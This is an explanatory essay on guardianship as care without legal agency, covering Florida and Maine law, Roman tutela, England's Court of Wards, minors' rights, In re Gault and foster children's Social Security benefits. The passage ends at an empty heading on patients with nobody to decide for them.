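# Guardianship and wardship as care without legal agency

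## What do wards keep, and what do they lose?

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which one person, the guardian, has the power to make decisions for another, the ward, on the ground that the ward cannot safely make them alone. A ward may be an orphaned child, or an adult with dementia or a severe brain injury. Governments have also declared whole peoples to be wards without assessing what each person could decide for themselves. A ward remains a legal person and still owns property, but the guardian manages that property and exercises many of the ward's other rights.

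Suppose a widow in Florida owns her house and has savings. She develops dementia, and a court finds her incapacitated and removes every right it can.

A ward whose right to manage property has been removed still owns her house but can no longer sell it. Section 744.3215 of the Florida Statutes, as reproduced by LegalFix, allows a court to take that right from her and delegate it to a guardian. The court may do the same with her right to contract, in which case a lease also needs the guardian's signature, and with her right to decide where she lives. If the guardian sells the house, the proceeds belong to the ward. FindLaw's copy of the section also gives her a right to prudent management of her property and to information about how the guardian is managing it. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) also list a right to have her preference about place and standard of living honoured.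 None of these rights lets her stop the sale herself, so she would have to persuade the guardian or a judge.

Surgery follows the same pattern. Consent to medical treatment passes to the guardian, and her own refusal no longer settles the matter.

The widow keeps a right to counsel, but she cannot hire a lawyer herself because she has lost the power to make contracts. The case notes in Syfert's *Florida Statutes* record a 1992 appeal ruling that denied a lawyer his fees because the ward "had no power to contract with" him, regardless of what the statute provided about counsel. She can therefore use her right to a lawyer only if somebody else provides one.

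A court may remove a ward's right to marry but cannot transfer it to a guardian, because marriage is too personal for a guardian to do on the ward's behalf. A ward who keeps the right to marry but not the right to contract needs the court's approval to marry. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a marriage without that approval is invalid, though the couple may still ask for approval after the wedding, according to the summary in Justia's *Smith v. Smith*. Cetient's *Glenda Martinez Smith v. J. Alan Smith* recounts that the ward's own lawyer, appointed by the guardianship court, sued to annul the marriage in that case.

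As with the right to marry, a court can remove a ward's right to vote but cannot transfer it to the guardian, so nobody casts that vote. Defaults vary by state. In Washington State, according to FindLaw, a ward keeps the right to vote unless the order states otherwise, and Skamania County's *Mental Competency and Voting Rights* confirms that a guardian there may not vote in the ward's place.

Some of the widow's rights stay with her, some pass to the guardian, and some, such as voting, driving and taking a job, go unused while the order lasts. In a statement of intent that the Florida Senate published with the guardianship law, the state's legislature found that a ruling of total incapacity "deprives such person of all her or his civil and legal rights". That is close to the truth about what she can do by her own decision, but it overstates the loss, because every ward keeps certain rights,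 including those to privacy, visitors, access to the courts and protection from abuse.

### Holding a right and using it

Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights, such as ownership of a house or legal protection against assault. A thematic study in the database of the Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte, Germany's human rights institute, describes it as having one's existence recognised in the legal order. Legal capacity is the power to exercise those rights by one's own decision, for example by selling, signing or suing. The widow still has legal personality but has lost most of her legal capacity.

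"Legal capacity" has a broader and a narrower meaning, which causes confusion. The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities uses the broader one. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014, copy on Atlas of Torture) says legal capacity includes both legal standing (holding rights and duties) and legal agency (exercising them). In the narrower sense that suits guardianship, legal capacity means only what the committee calls legal agency. Mental capacity is a person's actual skill at making decisions, which varies from one person to the next. Most of the argument about guardianship is about how far a weakness in mental capacity should reduce a person's legal capacity.

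A court that makes this link needs a test. A status test denies capacity to everyone in a category, such as people below a certain age, with a certain diagnosis or of a certain ancestry. A functional test checks, for each decision, whether the person can understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a choice. The widow might fail it for selling her house and pass it for choosing a doctor. The committee's comment, again as Atlas of Torture gives it, also describes an outcome approach, in which a person loses capacity for making a choice that others think harmful. This approach is the least defensible of the three, because it lets people decide only while they decide as others would.

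The committee goes much further, insisting in the copy of the comment held by the United Nations in Ukraine that an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity. Read strictly, this would rule out most adult guardianship. The committee had not softened its position by 2025, when it criticised Kiribati, in a review that the International Disability Alliance (2025) reproduces, for lacking supported decision-making, in which helpers explain and assist while the person keeps the legal power to decide.

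### A finding, a transfer and a duty

In every guardianship, somebody finds that a person is incapable, and power passes from that person to a guardian. The guardian owes a duty, which a supervisor, normally a court, enforces.

In Washington, a judge may appoint a guardian for an adult only after finding, on clear and convincing evidence, that no less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Order of appointment for guardian*. An order for a limited guardianship must state which powers the guardian receives. Justia's *2023 Revised Code of Washington* (2023) also lists sections on the guardian's duties, a plan, reports, monitoring and removal.

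American states use different names for the person who receives the power. The Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes for the states, and its latest guardianship act dates from 2017. The Montana Judicial Branch (2017) counted nineteen states that had adopted some version of the commission's guardianship law. A slide presentation on the act, *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective* (2019), defines a guardian as someone a court appoints to make decisions about an individual's personal affairs. In states that follow this usage, a conservator manages money and property. FindLaw's *Guardianship Overview in Florida* describes guardians of the person, of the property, or of both. California uses "conservator" for both roles.

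The state's authority to impose guardianship on an adult who has broken no law rests on parens patriae, the doctrine that the state may act as parent to people who cannot protect themselves. The guardian has a fiduciary duty to act for the ward's benefit and not his own. A guardian who sells the ward's house to his own brother at half its value breaches this duty.

What counts as her benefit is less clear. Under the best interests standard, a guardian chooses what he judges to be good for her, while under substituted judgment he tries to choose what she would have chosen. Suppose that for twenty years she told her friends she would never have another operation, and her doctors now recommend one that would probably give her two more years. A guardian applying best interests may well consent, but one applying substituted judgment should refuse. Florida's provision on honouring her preferences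 about where and how she lives is closer to substituted judgment.

People usually enforce the duties that others owe them by complaining, withholding payment, hiring a lawyer or suing. The supervisor matters because the finding of incapacity takes several of these means away from the widow, and may give her power to sue to the person she would want to sue.

### Roman guardians

Roman lawyers already had all three parts. They distinguished tutela from cura. Tutela covered children below puberty with no father or grandfather in authority over them, and women of any age in the same position. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, placed the insane and spendthrifts in cura under their nearest male-line relatives, and later law also gave curators to people between puberty and twenty-five. A child in tutela had some legal capacity. He could accept a promise of payment on his own but needed his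 guardian's authority to make one, because a child could improve his position alone but not worsen it.

The main source is *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, a textbook by a law teacher of the second century AD, which most lawyers call his Institutes. The rules it describes for children resemble modern guardianship. The praetor, a senior magistrate, made guardians give security against waste of the ward's property, but exempted those named in a father's will because the father had vouched for them. A guardian suspected of mismanagement could lose the post. When the child reached puberty, the guardian had to account for his dealings in court.

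Boys left guardianship at puberty, but women stayed in it until they had borne three children, or four if they were freedwomen under their former owner's guardianship. The old lawyers justified this by saying that women were flighty and easy to deceive. In Gordon and Robinson's translation of the *Institutes*, Gaius calls that argument "specious rather than true", because grown women ran their own affairs and the guardian gave his approval only as a formality, often after the praetor had forced him to.

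Gaius then notes an exception. If the guardian was the woman's former owner, or a father who had released her from his power, he could normally refuse to let her make a will, take on debts or sell her most valuable property. Gaius says openly that the rule protected the guardians, who stood to inherit from her and might otherwise lose the estate or receive less of it. A former owner's son could hold this guardianship while still a child who needed his own guardian's authority for any legal act, so nobody could have thought him a better judge of the woman's affairs than she was.

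Gaius was guessing about the motives of lawyers who lived centuries before him, so his doubt is weak evidence of why women's tutelage began. He is a much better witness to the practice of his own day, when a guardian's power had faded except where the guardian stood to gain from it.

### The Court of Wards

In England, guardians openly profited from wardship from the start. Great landholders held their land from the king in return for military service, which a child could not perform. When such a tenant died leaving a young heir, the king, as lord, took the land's income, custody of the child and the right to choose the child's spouse until the heir came of age. Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, traces how wardship outlived its military purpose. It lapsed as kings came to raise armies with cash, but Henry VII revived it as a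 source of money. A special court administered wardship from 1540. Parliament abolished it in 1646, during the Civil War, and a statute of 1660 made the abolition permanent.

The Court of Wards seldom looked after wards itself. It sold wardships to the next of kin or the highest bidder, or the Crown gave them away as rewards, according to The National Archives' *Court of Wards and Liveries 1540-1645*. Boys remained wards until twenty-one and girls until fourteen. In 1595 Charles Bussy bought the heiress Dorothy Dethicke and her estate for a little over £53. John Harpur then paid about £867 for her and married her to his youngest son. Bottomley estimates that about one inheritance in nine among the peerage and gentry led to wardship before 1543, and about one in four in the court's last three decades of peacetime operation.

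Much of the money never reached the Crown. Lord Burghley, who headed the court from 1561 to 1598, appears to have taken bribes that rivalled its official income. A note in his secretary's handwriting lists eleven payments for wardships totalling more than £3,100, where the court's own books show £906. The words "this note to be burned" appear at the bottom. Bottomley infers that the payments went to Burghley, and no other recipient seems likely.

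Buyers of wardships expected to recover what they had paid, and the easiest way was to strip the estate by felling its timber, exhausting its soil and letting its buildings rot. Two Venetian ambassadors, eighty years apart, reported home that English wards came of age to find their inheritance ruined. Court records contain surprisingly few complaints of this. Bottomley's explanation, that wards had little to gain by complaining, is more convincing than the possibility that the ambassadors exaggerated. A ward could sue or be sued only in the court that had sold his wardship. One ward proved there in 1600 that his stepfather had cut down £2,500 worth of wood, but he won only £13 in damages, and a lawyer's bill in that court could reach £905. County officers could inspect wards' lands every year, but Bottomley found no sign that any had sent in a report. In the first half of 1636 the court issued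 fourteen injunctions against waste, apparently none of them against a ward's guardian.

The record improved in one respect, as more children stayed with people who cared about them. Relatives bought a fifth of the wardships in Bottomley's figures for 1547–53 and 70 per cent of those in a smaller sample from 1640–41. The Crown had noticed that families would pay more, and in Somerset the average price rose from about three times the land's recorded annual income to nearly twelve times.

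The same court had custody of landowners with mental disabilities, perhaps five to seven new cases a year. The legal basis for this custody was an early form of parens patriae, not military tenure. The king acted as pater patriae, father of the country, with a duty to protect people who could not look after themselves. Their wardships were sold despite this protective justification. The National Archives' *Records of the Court of Wards and Liveries* lists money from the sale of wardships of "idiots and lunatics" alongside money from the sale of children's wardships.

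### Benign disenfranchisement

Benign disenfranchisement means taking away a person's power to decide, sue or vote and justifying it as being for that person's own good. "Benign" describes only the justification, and the person may or may not be better off.

Guardianship differs from slavery because it does not make the person someone else's property. Gaius placed wards among people who were in nobody's power but had a guardian, and he reserved the "greatest" loss of civil rights for those who lost both freedom and citizenship. The Florida widow has lost neither. She still owns her house, so anyone who takes it without right is stealing from her.

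Unlike guardianship, punishment is for an offence, and the court usually sets a term. The widow has done nothing wrong, but in one way this leaves her worse off, because she has no sentence to finish. She has a right to restoration, a court order returning her legal capacity, at the earliest possible time, but somebody must first decide that the time has come.

Care without agency can protect a ward or expose her. The widow may well be safer than a neighbour who has the same illness but no guardian, because the neighbour can still sign her house away to a persuasive stranger. But if that stranger is the widow's guardian, she is worse off than the neighbour, because his signature is valid and hers is not. Whether superior judgement could ever entitle one person to decide for another is a moral question that arises even when the guardian is honest. The practical danger lies in the third part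 of the arrangement, where the ward depends on someone other than the guardian being able to see what he is doing and having a reason to look.

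## Why is guardianship of children widely accepted?

Children are by far the largest group of people who lack most legal capacity, and few adults object. A child with living parents seldom has a court-appointed guardian, because parents hold most of a guardian's powers automatically. The law applies a status test, age, to everybody, without a judge examining each child first.

A child can own almost anything an adult can, including a house that his grandmother left him. Like the Florida widow, he usually cannot manage it, so a guardian or trustee does until he grows up. The rules for contracts are different and favour the child.

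### A sixteen-year-old buys a car

Suppose a 16-year-old boy pays a dealer $6,000 for a used car. Under the common-law rule, which American states still follow in some form, the contract is voidable, but only by the boy. If the car turns out to be worth $9,000, the dealer cannot use the buyer's age to undo the sale. If the boy regrets the purchase, he may cancel it at any time before he turns 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, return the car and recover his money. In many states he recovers the full price even if he has dented the car, though other states let the dealer deduct something for damage or use. If he keeps driving the car long after his eighteenth birthday without complaint, he has ratified the contract and can no longer cancel it.

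The main exception covers necessaries, which are things a child needs that his parents do not supply, such as food, clothing, shelter and medical care. He must pay a reasonable price for them, which may be less than the price he agreed to. Without the exception, few landlords would risk renting a room to a boy whose parents had thrown him out. A car does not normally count as a necessary, but a court might decide otherwise if he needed it to get to the job that supported him.

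The rule also has a drawback for the boy, since a dealer who knows the law may refuse to sell to him or insist that a parent sign. Still, the incapacity is mild. Unlike a Roman child in tutela, he can make a bargain on his own, and he, as the weaker party, decides whether to keep or cancel it.

### Powers that arrive in steps

Most children gain adult powers in stages. The Parliament of Australia's research paper *Lowering the voting age* notes that a 16-year-old Australian can work, pay tax, consent to sex and, in most states, learn to drive. Australians can serve in the defence force at 17, but must wait until 18 to buy alcohol, gamble or marry without their parents' consent.

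Children become criminally responsible long before they reach the age of majority. The common law treated children under seven as incapable of criminal intent and exposed older ones to trial and, at least in theory, adult punishment. In England and Wales the age of criminal responsibility is now ten, so a child can be tried for a crime years before he can vote. The usual defence of this gap is that knowing it is wrong to hit someone takes less judgement than deciding whether to take out a mortgage. That is true, but it implies that capacity depends on the decision, which a single age of majority does not reflect.

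Some rules do take the individual child into account. Many American states let a court emancipate a minor who already lives apart from his parents and supports himself, which gives him most adult powers early, though not the vote. In the leading medical case, from England, a mother named Victoria Gillick objected to official guidance that allowed doctors to prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled against her by three to two. According to *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, parental rights last only as long as the child needs them for protection, and they yield when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind.

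Gillick therefore puts a functional test inside a status rule. A 14-year-old may understand enough to consent to a filling but not to heart surgery. The test's weakness is that an adult still judges her understanding, and a doctor who dislikes her choice may be tempted to find that she has not understood it. A competent child can also consent to treatment by herself, but later English judges kept a power to override her refusal.

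### Votes at sixteen

About 90 per cent of countries and territories set the voting age at 18 or higher, according to UNICEF (cited in Michigan Public, 2025). Brazil lowered it to 16 in 1988, Austria in 2007, Ecuador in 2008, Argentina in 2012 and Malta in 2018. Scotland and Wales let 16-year-olds vote for their own parliaments, and Belgium and Germany let them vote in European Parliament elections. New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a minimum age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to be free from age discrimination, but the government that took office after the 2023 election refused to change the age.

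The United Kingdom is close to joining the list. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) describes a bill that would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections and open registration at 14. Children in local authority care could register in the area of the authority responsible for them. The bill had reached its third reading in the Commons by early September 2026, when Stephen Morgan MP's *Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds a step closer to voting* (2026) reported his vote for it. On 24 November it was still in committee in the House of Lords, according to the British Overseas Voters Forum's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026).

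The House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists peers' amendments to keep the voting age at 18, to try 17 or to hold a referendum within two years. None looks likely to stop the change. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* reports that the Conservative front bench said it would not oppose a manifesto commitment. The number of new voters was put at 1.7 million in the same debate.

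Opponents of votes at 16 usually argue from immaturity, since the brain keeps developing until about 25. Supporters reply that voting mostly uses "cold cognition", or unhurried reasoning. According to a summary by the Australian parliament's researchers, this is typically well developed by 16, while "hot cognition", which people use under pressure or strong emotion, matures later. This is a fair reply, but the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian campaign group, makes the stronger argument that nobody over 18 has to show any political maturity to vote. If the right to vote depended on competence, adults would have to be tested too.

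John Holt, an American writer on education, took this reasoning to its conclusion in *Escape from Childhood* (1974), where he proposed giving adult rights, including the vote, to any child who wanted to use them. Most people would not go nearly that far, partly because giving a five-year-old the vote would in practice give his parents an extra one. An age limit is easier to defend as a waiting period that is the same for everyone than as a measure of anyone's judgement.

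### Locke on parental power

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke gave the classic justification for denying children full freedom until they grow up. He was answering Robert Filmer, who had derived the authority of kings from the authority of fathers. If Filmer was right, adults were subject to their king just as children are to their father. Locke wanted to defend parental power while denying that it could justify the authority of kings.

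Locke held that children are not born in a full state of equality, "though they are born to it". His argument starts from freedom, which he understood as directing one's own actions within the law. Only someone who can reason can know what the law requires. A young child cannot yet do so and would come to harm if left to his own will, so someone else has to decide for him. Parents have that power because they have a duty to raise the child until he can manage without them. Their power then ends, and the son is as free as his father.

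On this account, parental power belongs to whoever raises the child. Locke thought that a father who abandoned his child lost this power and that a foster father who raised the child gained it. It also follows that a parent may not use the power for his own profit, a rule that most buyers at the Court of Wards would have broken.

The argument depends on the child growing into reason. Locke recognized that some people never do, and held that they stayed under their parents' government for life. This was consistent, but in those cases the justification loses the prospect of independence that made it attractive. It fits the widow with dementia even less well, because nobody is preparing her for independence. Locke also did not explain how to tell when someone has acquired reason. He accepted 21 as the usual age, using a status test in place of a functional one.

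### Why people put up with it

Several features of ordinary childhood make wardship easier to bear. It is temporary, and it ends at a set age whether or not the guardian agrees. Everyone goes through it, so the guardians were once wards themselves, and most of them love the child. These features usually occur together, so unusual cases are needed to show how much each one contributes.

A guardianship is not acceptable merely because it is temporary. Wardship under the Court of Wards was temporary too, and heirs came of age to find their timber felled. But people do seem to resent a restriction more when they can never outgrow it. Under a British law of April 2026, anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 can never legally buy tobacco in the UK, as The Week's *The changing world of the British teenager* explains. The ban applies to one kind of purchase, does not affect legal capacity and may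 save many lives. Even so, a 17-year-old covered by it today will still be covered at 60, while a neighbour a year older will not, and critics of the ban have already promised to repeal it.

Everyone passes through childhood, so guardianship of children marks nobody as an inferior kind of person and treats people alike over a whole life. Every legislator who votes on children's rights has lived without those rights and can remember what it was like. But few legislators have been in foster care or a juvenile institution, so children there cannot rely on anyone in power remembering their situation.

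Ancient Rome is the best test of whether guardianship of children needs to end at a fixed age. A Roman father normally kept his power over his children until he died, however old they were. He had been a son himself, his sons could expect to become fathers, and he presumably loved them about as much as modern fathers do. Yet a man of forty whose father was alive could own little or nothing in his own right. A fixed age of majority would have freed him, whereas his father's love and their shared experience had not.

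Ending guardianship at a fixed age works because it takes the decision away from the guardian, who might want to continue. A widow under guardianship needs a judge to restore her capacity, and her guardian may oppose her, but a young man who turns 18 needs no petition or medical evidence. His mother has to hand over his money even if she believes, probably rightly, that she manages it better than he will. The rule is crude, but it is worth having even though some capable 15-year-olds must wait and some foolish 19-year-olds sign ruinous loans.

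Until children come of age, their parents' love provides most of their protection. Courts rarely check how parents care for a child at home. Parents' memories of their own childhoods protect children less, because people also remember harsh treatment as having done them good. When the state takes over from the parents, guardianship still ends at adulthood, but the guardian can't be assumed to love the child, so some other check is needed.

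### Gerald Gault

On the morning of 8 June 1964 the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, took 15-year-old Gerald Gault and a friend into custody. A neighbour, Mrs Cook, had complained of a lewd telephone call. Gerald was already on probation for being with a boy who stole a wallet. His parents were at work and nobody told them, according to the US Supreme Court's account in *In re Gault* (1967). His mother came home that evening, found him missing and sent his brother to look for him.

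At the hearing the next day nobody took an oath or kept a record, and Mrs Cook did not attend. Mrs Gault remembered her son saying that he had only dialled the number and passed the telephone to his friend, but the judge remembered him admitting to one of the remarks. At a second hearing, on 15 June, Mrs Gault asked for Mrs Cook to come and identify which boy had spoken, and the judge said Mrs Cook did not have to attend. He then committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until the age of 21, unless the authorities released him earlier.

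Gerald could be held for up to six years, while an adult who made the same call faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail. When a lawyer later asked the judge for his legal grounds, he said, among other things, that Gerald was "habitually involved in immoral matters". The judge based this on some other nuisance calls and a two-year-old report about a stolen baseball glove, which had never led to a hearing.

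Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, so the parents sought habeas corpus, a court order to free someone whom the authorities are holding unlawfully. They lost in the state courts but won in the U.S. Supreme Court in May 1967.

Arizona's system was based on the theory that the state was acting for the child's good. The reformers who created juvenile courts, beginning in Illinois in 1899, were appalled to see children serving long sentences among hardened criminals. They wanted a fatherly judge who would ask what the child needed, and they thought rules of evidence and defence lawyers would only hinder a state acting as parens patriae. Defenders of the system added that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody", so the state took nothing from him when it replaced his parents' custody with its own.

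McKee's *In Re Gault (1967) 387 U.S. 1* reproduces the Court's answer in abridged form. The Court did not question anyone's good intentions, but it noted that parens patriae came from cases about protecting children and their property and had no history in criminal law. It also pointed out that an industrial school confines a child, whatever the school is called. There was little evidence of the promised benefits. In Washington, DC, about 66 per cent of the 16- and 17-year-olds whom the police youth division referred to the juvenile court in fiscal 1966 had been there before. Without a comparison group, that figure cannot show that informal hearings cause reoffending, but it weakens the claim that children were getting something valuable in exchange for their rights. The Court also cited sociologists who argued that a child who meets a kindly, informal court and then a stern punishment may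 feel tricked.

The opinion is most persuasive where it treats procedure as a way to establish facts. The judge never spoke to the one witness who might have recognised the voice, so he sent Gerald away for years without establishing who had made the remarks. The Court concluded that "unbridled discretion, however benevolently motivated, is frequently a poor substitute for principle and procedure," and required written notice of the charges, a lawyer, protection against self-incrimination and the chance to cross-examine witnesses. Arizona had argued that the probation officer could look after the child's interests, but Gerald's probation officer had filed the petition against him, testified against him and run the detention home that held him.

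The ruling covered only the hearing that decides whether a child is delinquent. The justices dwelt on the gap between six years and two months but did not forbid it, so a boy with a good lawyer could still have been found delinquent after a fair hearing and confined until 21. The encyclopedia entry *Gault, In Re 387 U.S. 1 (1967)* traces the later decisions. The Court required proof beyond reasonable doubt in 1970 but refused juveniles a constitutional right to a jury in 1971.

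### Foster children's benefits

American states have made money from foster children. When a working parent dies, Social Security pays the child a monthly survivor benefit averaging around $1,100. A child cannot manage the money, so the government pays it to a "representative payee", and for a child in foster care the payee is often the state's own child welfare agency. NPR's *Trump administration tells states to end 'orphan tax' on foster kids* (2026) describes how agencies have routinely kept the payments to cover the cost of care. Justin Kasieta was 13 when his father died, and he later went into care. He says Michigan took $18,000 of his benefits over three years.

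The law already obliges states to provide foster care to every child who needs it, so a child whose Social Security benefits pay for her care gets the same bed and meals as a child with no benefits, and leaves with nothing saved. For this reason, states can't justify the practice by comparing themselves to a surviving parent, who would also spend the money on food and rent. The Supreme Court did hold in 2003 that the practice did not violate the Social Security Act.

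The sums are large for the children. *The Orphan Tax, Part II* (Project Milk Carton, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, quotes a federal notice of November 2024 that put payments to agencies on behalf of foster children at about $190 million in 2023. The agencies saved an average of 12 per cent of this money, and no state saved more than 31 per cent. The newsletter treats the rest as lost to the children, which is probably an overstatement, since a payee may properly spend benefits on a child's current needs. The Government Accountability Office found that payees managed over $270 million for roughly 44,000 foster children in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop's *SSA has outreach to do for its foster care data exchange* (2026).

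Many of these children did not know that the money existed, so they could hardly complain. According to Project Milk Carton, Alaska's Supreme Court held in 2025 that the state violated the children's right to due process by taking their benefits without notice. Gerald Gault's parents had won a right to notice when their son's liberty was at stake, and the Alaska ruling extends that right to a child's money. The court also ruled that the children could not recover what the state had already taken.

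Reform has since moved quickly. NPR and The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, exposed the practice in 2021, and several states ended it. In December 2025 Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of child welfare, wrote to the governors of 39 states telling them to stop taking survivor benefits. Keller (2026), in *HHS says nine states, including Florida, Texas and New York, still take*, reports that by 16 November 2026 his department counted 41 states that had ended or substantially reformed the practice. The remaining nine were Connecticut, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania, Texas and Wisconsin. The department estimates that survivor benefits amount to 0.22 per cent of a state's child welfare budget, so states gained very little by taking this money from orphans.

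Iowa's new system is one alternative to the old one. *Governor announces change to survivor benefits investment for foster care youth* (Opsahl, 2026) explains that the state will put the benefits into accounts, return them to the family if the child goes home within a year, and otherwise invest them until the child leaves care.

The federal count covers only survivor benefits. Disabled foster children may receive a different payment, Supplemental Security Income, which most states have not promised to save. Thirteen states conserve all of a foster child's benefits and six conserve part, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Ending the “Orphan Tax” Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Supervision also has gaps. Social Security relies on data from the states to learn that a child has entered or left a foster home and may need a new payee. As of July 2026, only 25 states were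 sending this data, and no other state had started since 2024.

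## How does a court place an adult under guardianship, and how does it end?

An adult's guardianship does not end at a set age, as a child's does, and usually lasts until a court ends it or the ward dies. Court procedure therefore has to provide much of the protection that children get from their parents.

Procedures vary by state, but the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a 2017 model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, is the best guide to what reformers think a careful court should do. Maine has adopted it. Suppose a 78-year-old retired electrician lives alone in Maine. He has twice left a pan burning on the stove and has paid a roofer three times for the same repair. His daughter wants to become his guardian, but he wants her to stop interfering.

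### From petition to hearing

The electrician's daughter begins by filing a petition to become his guardian, who makes personal and medical decisions, and his conservator, who manages his money. The two procedures are similar. In most states, anyone interested in a person's welfare may file, according to ElderLawAnswers' *The Ins and Outs of Guardianship and Conservatorship*, so a neighbour or a hospital could also do so. Under the uniform act, she must explain why less restrictive measures, such as automatic bill payments and a stove that switches itself off, would not be enough. If she wants full powers, she must also explain why limited powers would not suffice. The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) expects the act's model forms to make limited orders easier to request and write. At this stage, the judge has only the daughter's description of the electrician.

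Somebody must then hand him the petition in person, with a notice of his rights, before the court can grant it. Notice protects a man who can read a legal document and act on it, but if the daughter is right about his memory, he may put the papers in a drawer and forget them.

The court therefore also sends a visitor to see him. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* require the visitor to have training or experience in the kind of limitation the petition alleges. She must interview the daughter and then the electrician face to face. She must explain to him the petition, his rights at the hearing and a guardian's powers in the way he understands best. She also records whether he wants a guardian, whom he would accept, and how broad he thinks the powers should be and how long they should last. She may be the first neutral person to hear his side. The length of her visit matters a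 great deal, because someone with early dementia can be lucid in the morning and confused by late afternoon.

A professional evaluation comes next, if the electrician asks for one or the judge needs more information. The evaluator must have nothing to gain from the result and must go beyond a diagnosis to describe what the electrician can and cannot do and whether he is likely to improve. In hospitals, poor timing can make the evaluation misleading. Hirschel and Smetanka (2022) point out that staff often assess a patient's capacity very soon after admission, when he may be at his worst. Dehydration, a urinary infection or a new medicine can confuse an old man who would think clearly again in two weeks, but a guardianship based on that assessment does not lapse when he recovers.

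States that adopt the act can choose between two rules on lawyers, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017). A state may appoint a lawyer for any respondent (the person whom the petition concerns) who requests one, or for every respondent, whether or not he can afford one. The second rule is better, since the people who most need a lawyer are the least likely to ask. The act also requires an appointed lawyer to argue for what the client wants, as far as the lawyer can determine it. Some lawyers instead tell the judge what they think would be best for the client. If the electrician's lawyer does that and agrees with the daughter, nobody in the courtroom is arguing for what he wants.

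With narrow exceptions, the act forbids holding a hearing without the respondent present. The daughter has to prove that he cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care because he cannot take in and evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with help. She must also show that nothing less restrictive would meet those needs. The standard is clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter than "more likely than not" but looser than the criminal standard. The burnt pans show that he is in danger, but not that he is unable to understand the danger and agree to a safer stove.

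No one knows how often judges hold petitioners to this standard. The Legal Services Corporation's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025) notes that there is little public information on how courts decide these cases. Many hearings are uncontested, so the judge hears only the petitioner's side and has little reason to doubt it.

A petitioner can also postpone most of these steps by showing an emergency. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints the act's commentary on emergency guardians for children, which describes the procedure for adults as similar. The suggested limit on an emergency appointment is 60 days, with one extension. If the judge appoints someone without warning, the respondent must get notice within 48 hours and a hearing within five days. The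 appointment is not supposed to count as evidence that he needs a permanent guardian. But an emergency guardian can move the electrician into a nursing home within those 60 days, which makes his claim that he can live alone much harder to test.

### The order and the years after it

If the daughter wins, the judge can make a limited order that lets her pay the bills while her father still chooses his doctors and his home. The judge can also authorise a single transaction, such as the sale of a house, without appointing anyone. The Kansas Judicial Council counts this option among the act's main improvements. A judge who grants a full guardianship must explain why a limited one would not work.

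In practice most orders are full. *Understanding the Gap*, a law review article on this mismatch, cites a national study of public guardianship by Pamela Teaster and colleagues (2007), which found limited orders in under 10 per cent of cases. Public guardians serve people who have nobody else and who may be more impaired than other wards, so full orders may be less common among wards in general. Convenience probably explains much of the preference for full orders. A full order saves the family another trip to court when dementia gets worse, but it also removes powers that the electrician can still use.

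The daughter must then file a plan for his care, and a report at least once a year. She should use substituted judgment, and consider his best interests only if she cannot tell what he would want or if his choice would harm him unreasonably. *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement by AARP, the American organisation for older people, endorses this order. The order does not settle the hardest disputes, such as this one, in which he wants to stay at home and his daughter thinks that would harm him.

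Each report can show the court that the ward has improved, but only if the guardian files it and somebody reads it. In *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa*, Swenson (2020) drew a random sample of open guardianships from all 99 Iowa counties. Some courts wanted medical documentation every year and others only every five years. More than half of the cases had at least one late filing, and a third had one within the past two years. A guardian who files late may still give excellent care, but without a current medical report the court cannot tell whether the ward still needs a guardian. According to AARP, most state laws concentrate on a fair hearing, and only a handful of states protect a ward's rights afterward.

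### One decision at a time in England

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, uses a functional test for each decision. It presumes that every adult has capacity. A person lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Before treating him as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help him. The electrician might lack capacity to negotiate with roofers in the morning but have capacity to decide about a flu vaccination that afternoon.

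Under the act, an unwise choice is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity. The Court of Protection, which hears these cases, applied this rule in 2015 to a woman known as C, who had damaged her kidneys in an overdose. She refused dialysis that would probably have saved her, because she dreaded living on older, poorer and less attractive. The judge accepted that many people would think her reasons bad, but he found that she could understand and weigh the choice, so the hospital could not treat her against her will. She died soon afterwards. People who think the judge was wrong are probably using the outcome approach, which judges capacity by the choice a person makes.

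The same principle applies in American law, at least formally. ElderLawAnswers explains that foolish spending does not by itself make an adult incompetent. England sets a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. The larger difference is what follows a finding of incapacity. An American finding can take away a whole set of rights indefinitely, whereas an English finding concerns one decision at one time, and the court must prefer making that decision itself to appointing a deputy, the English equivalent of a guardian.

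England also keeps most of these decisions out of court. A carer who reasonably believes that someone lacks capacity may usually act in that person's best interests without asking a judge. This spares many people with dementia a full guardianship, but it also means nobody independent checks most findings of incapacity. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the act in 2014 concluded that social workers and doctors often misunderstood it, and that a paternalistic culture persisted.

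### Patients with nobody to decide for them

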